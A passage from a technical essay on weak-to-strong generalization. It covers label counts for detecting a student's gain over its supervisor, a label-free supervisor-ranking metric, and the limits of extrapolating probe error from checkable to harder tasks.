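Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the trusted labels, γ is the size of the gain or loss, and δ is the accepted probability of getting its sign wrong. The standard error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and has to fall well below γ, which explains the factor σ²/γ². Halving γ therefore takes four times as many labels. Because large errors are rare under Gaussian noise, reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% takes only about three-quarters more labels.

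Li and Cai derive this formula for examples with a misfit of 1. Noise enters the estimate multiplied by 2q, so in general the number of labels it adds is proportional to the misfit. For a misfit of 1, a noise variance of 0.25, a gain of either +0.1 or −0.1, and a 5% chance of error, their lower bound implies that any method needs at least about 80 labels. The simple average needs about 270 when noise is the only source of uncertainty.

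Unlike fitting a least-squares probe, determining the sign of the gain does not require more correct labels as the number of features grows, because the sign depends on only one unknown number.

A bound on the labels limits the standard error without any assumption about the noise. Suppose the trusted labels lie between −1 and 1 and the misfit is 0.04. The product y·q then has a standard deviation of at most √0.04 = 0.2. The formula for the gain doubles this, so the standard error of the estimated gain is at most 0.4/√n, which is 0.01 with 1,600 labels. An estimated gain of 0.04 would then be at least four standard errors above zero. By comparison, knowing that ε was exactly 0.01 would only place the gain between 0 and 0.08.

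This calculation amounts to the direct comparison of student and supervisor mentioned earlier. For each labelled input,

(g − y)² − (s − y)² = g² − s² − 2y·q.

The y² terms cancel, and the average of the right side is the gain. The comparison doesn't use ε or the student class, so it also works when training changes the whole network or includes a penalty on the weights. Unlabelled inputs help only to estimate the average of g² − s². Without them, if g, s and y all lie between −1 and 1, the upper limit on the standard error in the example doubles to 0.8/√n.

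Anyone who tests many supervisors on the same trusted labels and picks the one with the best result has to allow for that selection. Li and Cai simulated how many labels were needed to get every supervisor's sign right in 90% of runs. When all the students dropped the same function, 100 to 110 labels were enough for any number of supervisors from 2 to 256. When the dropped functions were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 to 749. A random sample of labels can also miss rare inputs. A group that makes up 0.1% of the inputs has a 20% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,600, which matters if the errors in that group are very large.

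An estimate of ε is more useful before training, when there is no student to test. A team choosing between base models or layers can use it to find the lowest error that any linear student could reach with each set of features. They can also use it to work out how large the misfit must be for them to be certain of a gain. Another possible use is to apply a judgement made on tasks with trusted labels to tasks without them.

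### A label-free metric that predicts trends

Xue and colleagues derive a metric that uses no task labels. In experiments with 52 language models, it predicted which supervisors would produce better students. This seems at first to contradict the impossibility result.

The metric compares the features of the two models. For a given set of inputs, any possible labelling is a list of numbers. Let P_w pick out the part of such a list that the supervisor's main features can fit, and let P_s do the same for the student's. Both also shrink the result somewhat to reflect regularisation. The metric is

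‖P_s(I − P_w)‖,

where I leaves the list unchanged. It takes the part of a labelling that the supervisor's features miss, keeps what the student's features can express, and reports the largest length this can have for any list of length 1.

A supervisor trained on correct labels misses the part of those labels that its features cannot fit. The student reproduces the part of that error within the span of its own features, which is the in-span error from earlier sections. Xue and colleagues prove that the mean squared distance between this student and the same model trained on correct labels is at most the metric squared times the mean square of the correct labels, plus a term that vanishes in the limit of their assumptions.

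They tested the metric by fixing a strong model and varying its supervisor. In one experiment, 22 text-embedding models supervised NV-Embed-v2 on two datasets of moral judgements, with training limited to a linear classifier. In another, 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension, and training updated the whole network. The metric correlated strongly with the student's error in both experiments. On reading comprehension, the correlation stayed strong among the smaller supervisors, even though the size of their representations predicted the student's error poorly.

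The theory assumes that each supervisor learned the same task from correct labels, by a known kind of regression on known features. Like the training rules in the leakage law, this is outside information about how the weak labels relate to the target. Li and Cai's two worlds do not satisfy the assumption, because a least-squares or ridge fit can never have a larger mean square than its target, and their weak labels have a mean square of 6 while the targets have a mean square of 1.25.

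The metric concerns how close the student comes to its own ceiling, not whether it beats its supervisor. When the strong model and the task are fixed, ε is the same for every supervisor. The metric can therefore rank students without an estimate of ε, but the best-ranked student could still be worse than its supervisor.

In Li and Cai's example with two exactly trained supervisors, the metric without regularisation is √(5/6), or about 0.91, for both supervisors and both targets. The labels have a mean square of 6, so the first student should be within a squared distance of 5 from the same model trained on correct labels. The true squared distance is 1.5 for one target and about 4.2 for the other. The bound holds in both cases, although the student beats its supervisor in only one.

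The language-model results also relied slightly on correct labels, although the metric itself does not. For the experiment with Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried a range of settings for the metric on each dataset and reported the best. They needed correct labels to measure the students' errors, and needed those errors to choose the best setting. The choice probably did not create the correlation, since even the worst settings gave a correlation of around 0.6.

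### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

If a task has no trusted labels, one could estimate its ε from similar tasks, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the values will be close. For example, with independent coordinates x₁ and x₂ as features, the target x₁ has an ε of 0 and the target x₁·x₂ has an ε of 1, although the features and inputs are identical. Even for a single concept, the residual can grow on new inputs.

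The problem extends beyond ε. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data works for every kind of change in the data. Methods that do well in practice use signals such as the classifier's confidence or its agreement with other classifiers, and *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes that they all need some assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same point to AI agents that do research. If people cannot evaluate performance on a task, they cannot directly measure how well training on easy tasks carries over to it.

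If someone measured ε on 19 randomly chosen tasks, a 20th chosen from the same population would have a 5% chance of having the largest ε. This modest inference depends on random sampling, and tasks that people cannot check are not a random sample. They tend to be harder, and difficulty may affect how well a linear readout can work.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested linear probes on true-or-false tasks that they made harder while keeping the underlying facts the same. The easiest statements place one city in a country. The harder ones state how many cities in a list belong to a country, so checking them requires counting. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on the easy tasks reached an almost perfect AUROC. A probe trained and tested on lists of five cities reached 0.82. For arithmetic statements with three operations, AUROC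 was only 0.59 with one version of the prompt.

These results suggest that ε measured on easy tasks could be too low for harder ones. They do not show how large ε is, because an AUROC cannot be converted into a value of ε. The probes for five-city lists were also trained on 1,400 examples with 4,096 features, so part of the drop could be estimation error. Longer statements may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to counting. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

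A probe trained on two-city lists scored just 0.57 on five-city lists. This failure to transfer is weaker evidence about ε than the drop to 0.82, because a weak-to-strong student learns a new readout from weak labels on the hard task and doesn't have to reuse one from an easier task. The relevant question is whether any good linear readout exists for the hard task.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, show that a linear readout that works fairly well for every task can be missed when labels from one task are unavailable. They trained linear probes to predict whether a language model had answered correctly on seven datasets. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions, but mostly not to biology or mathematics. Neither training on the other six datasets together nor combining their six separate probes fixed this.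 Yet a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the probes trained for each one.

Results differ on how much finetuning on easy examples helps with hard problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data, but its own experiments found only limited transfer in either direction. Since finetuning can change the features, neither result gives a value for ε.

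A more careful way to use checkable tasks would be to measure ε at several levels of difficulty. If ε rises with difficulty, its average over those tasks would be too optimistic for harder ones. If it stays flat, extrapolating to somewhat harder tasks is more reasonable, though still an assumption. The misfit on the uncheckable task then determines how far the true ε can exceed the measured value before the gain becomes uncertain. If the measured ε is 0.01 and the misfit is 0.20, the gain remains certain until the true ε reaches 0.05, five times the measured value. With a misfit of 0.05, the gain becomes uncertain once the true ε reaches 0.0125.
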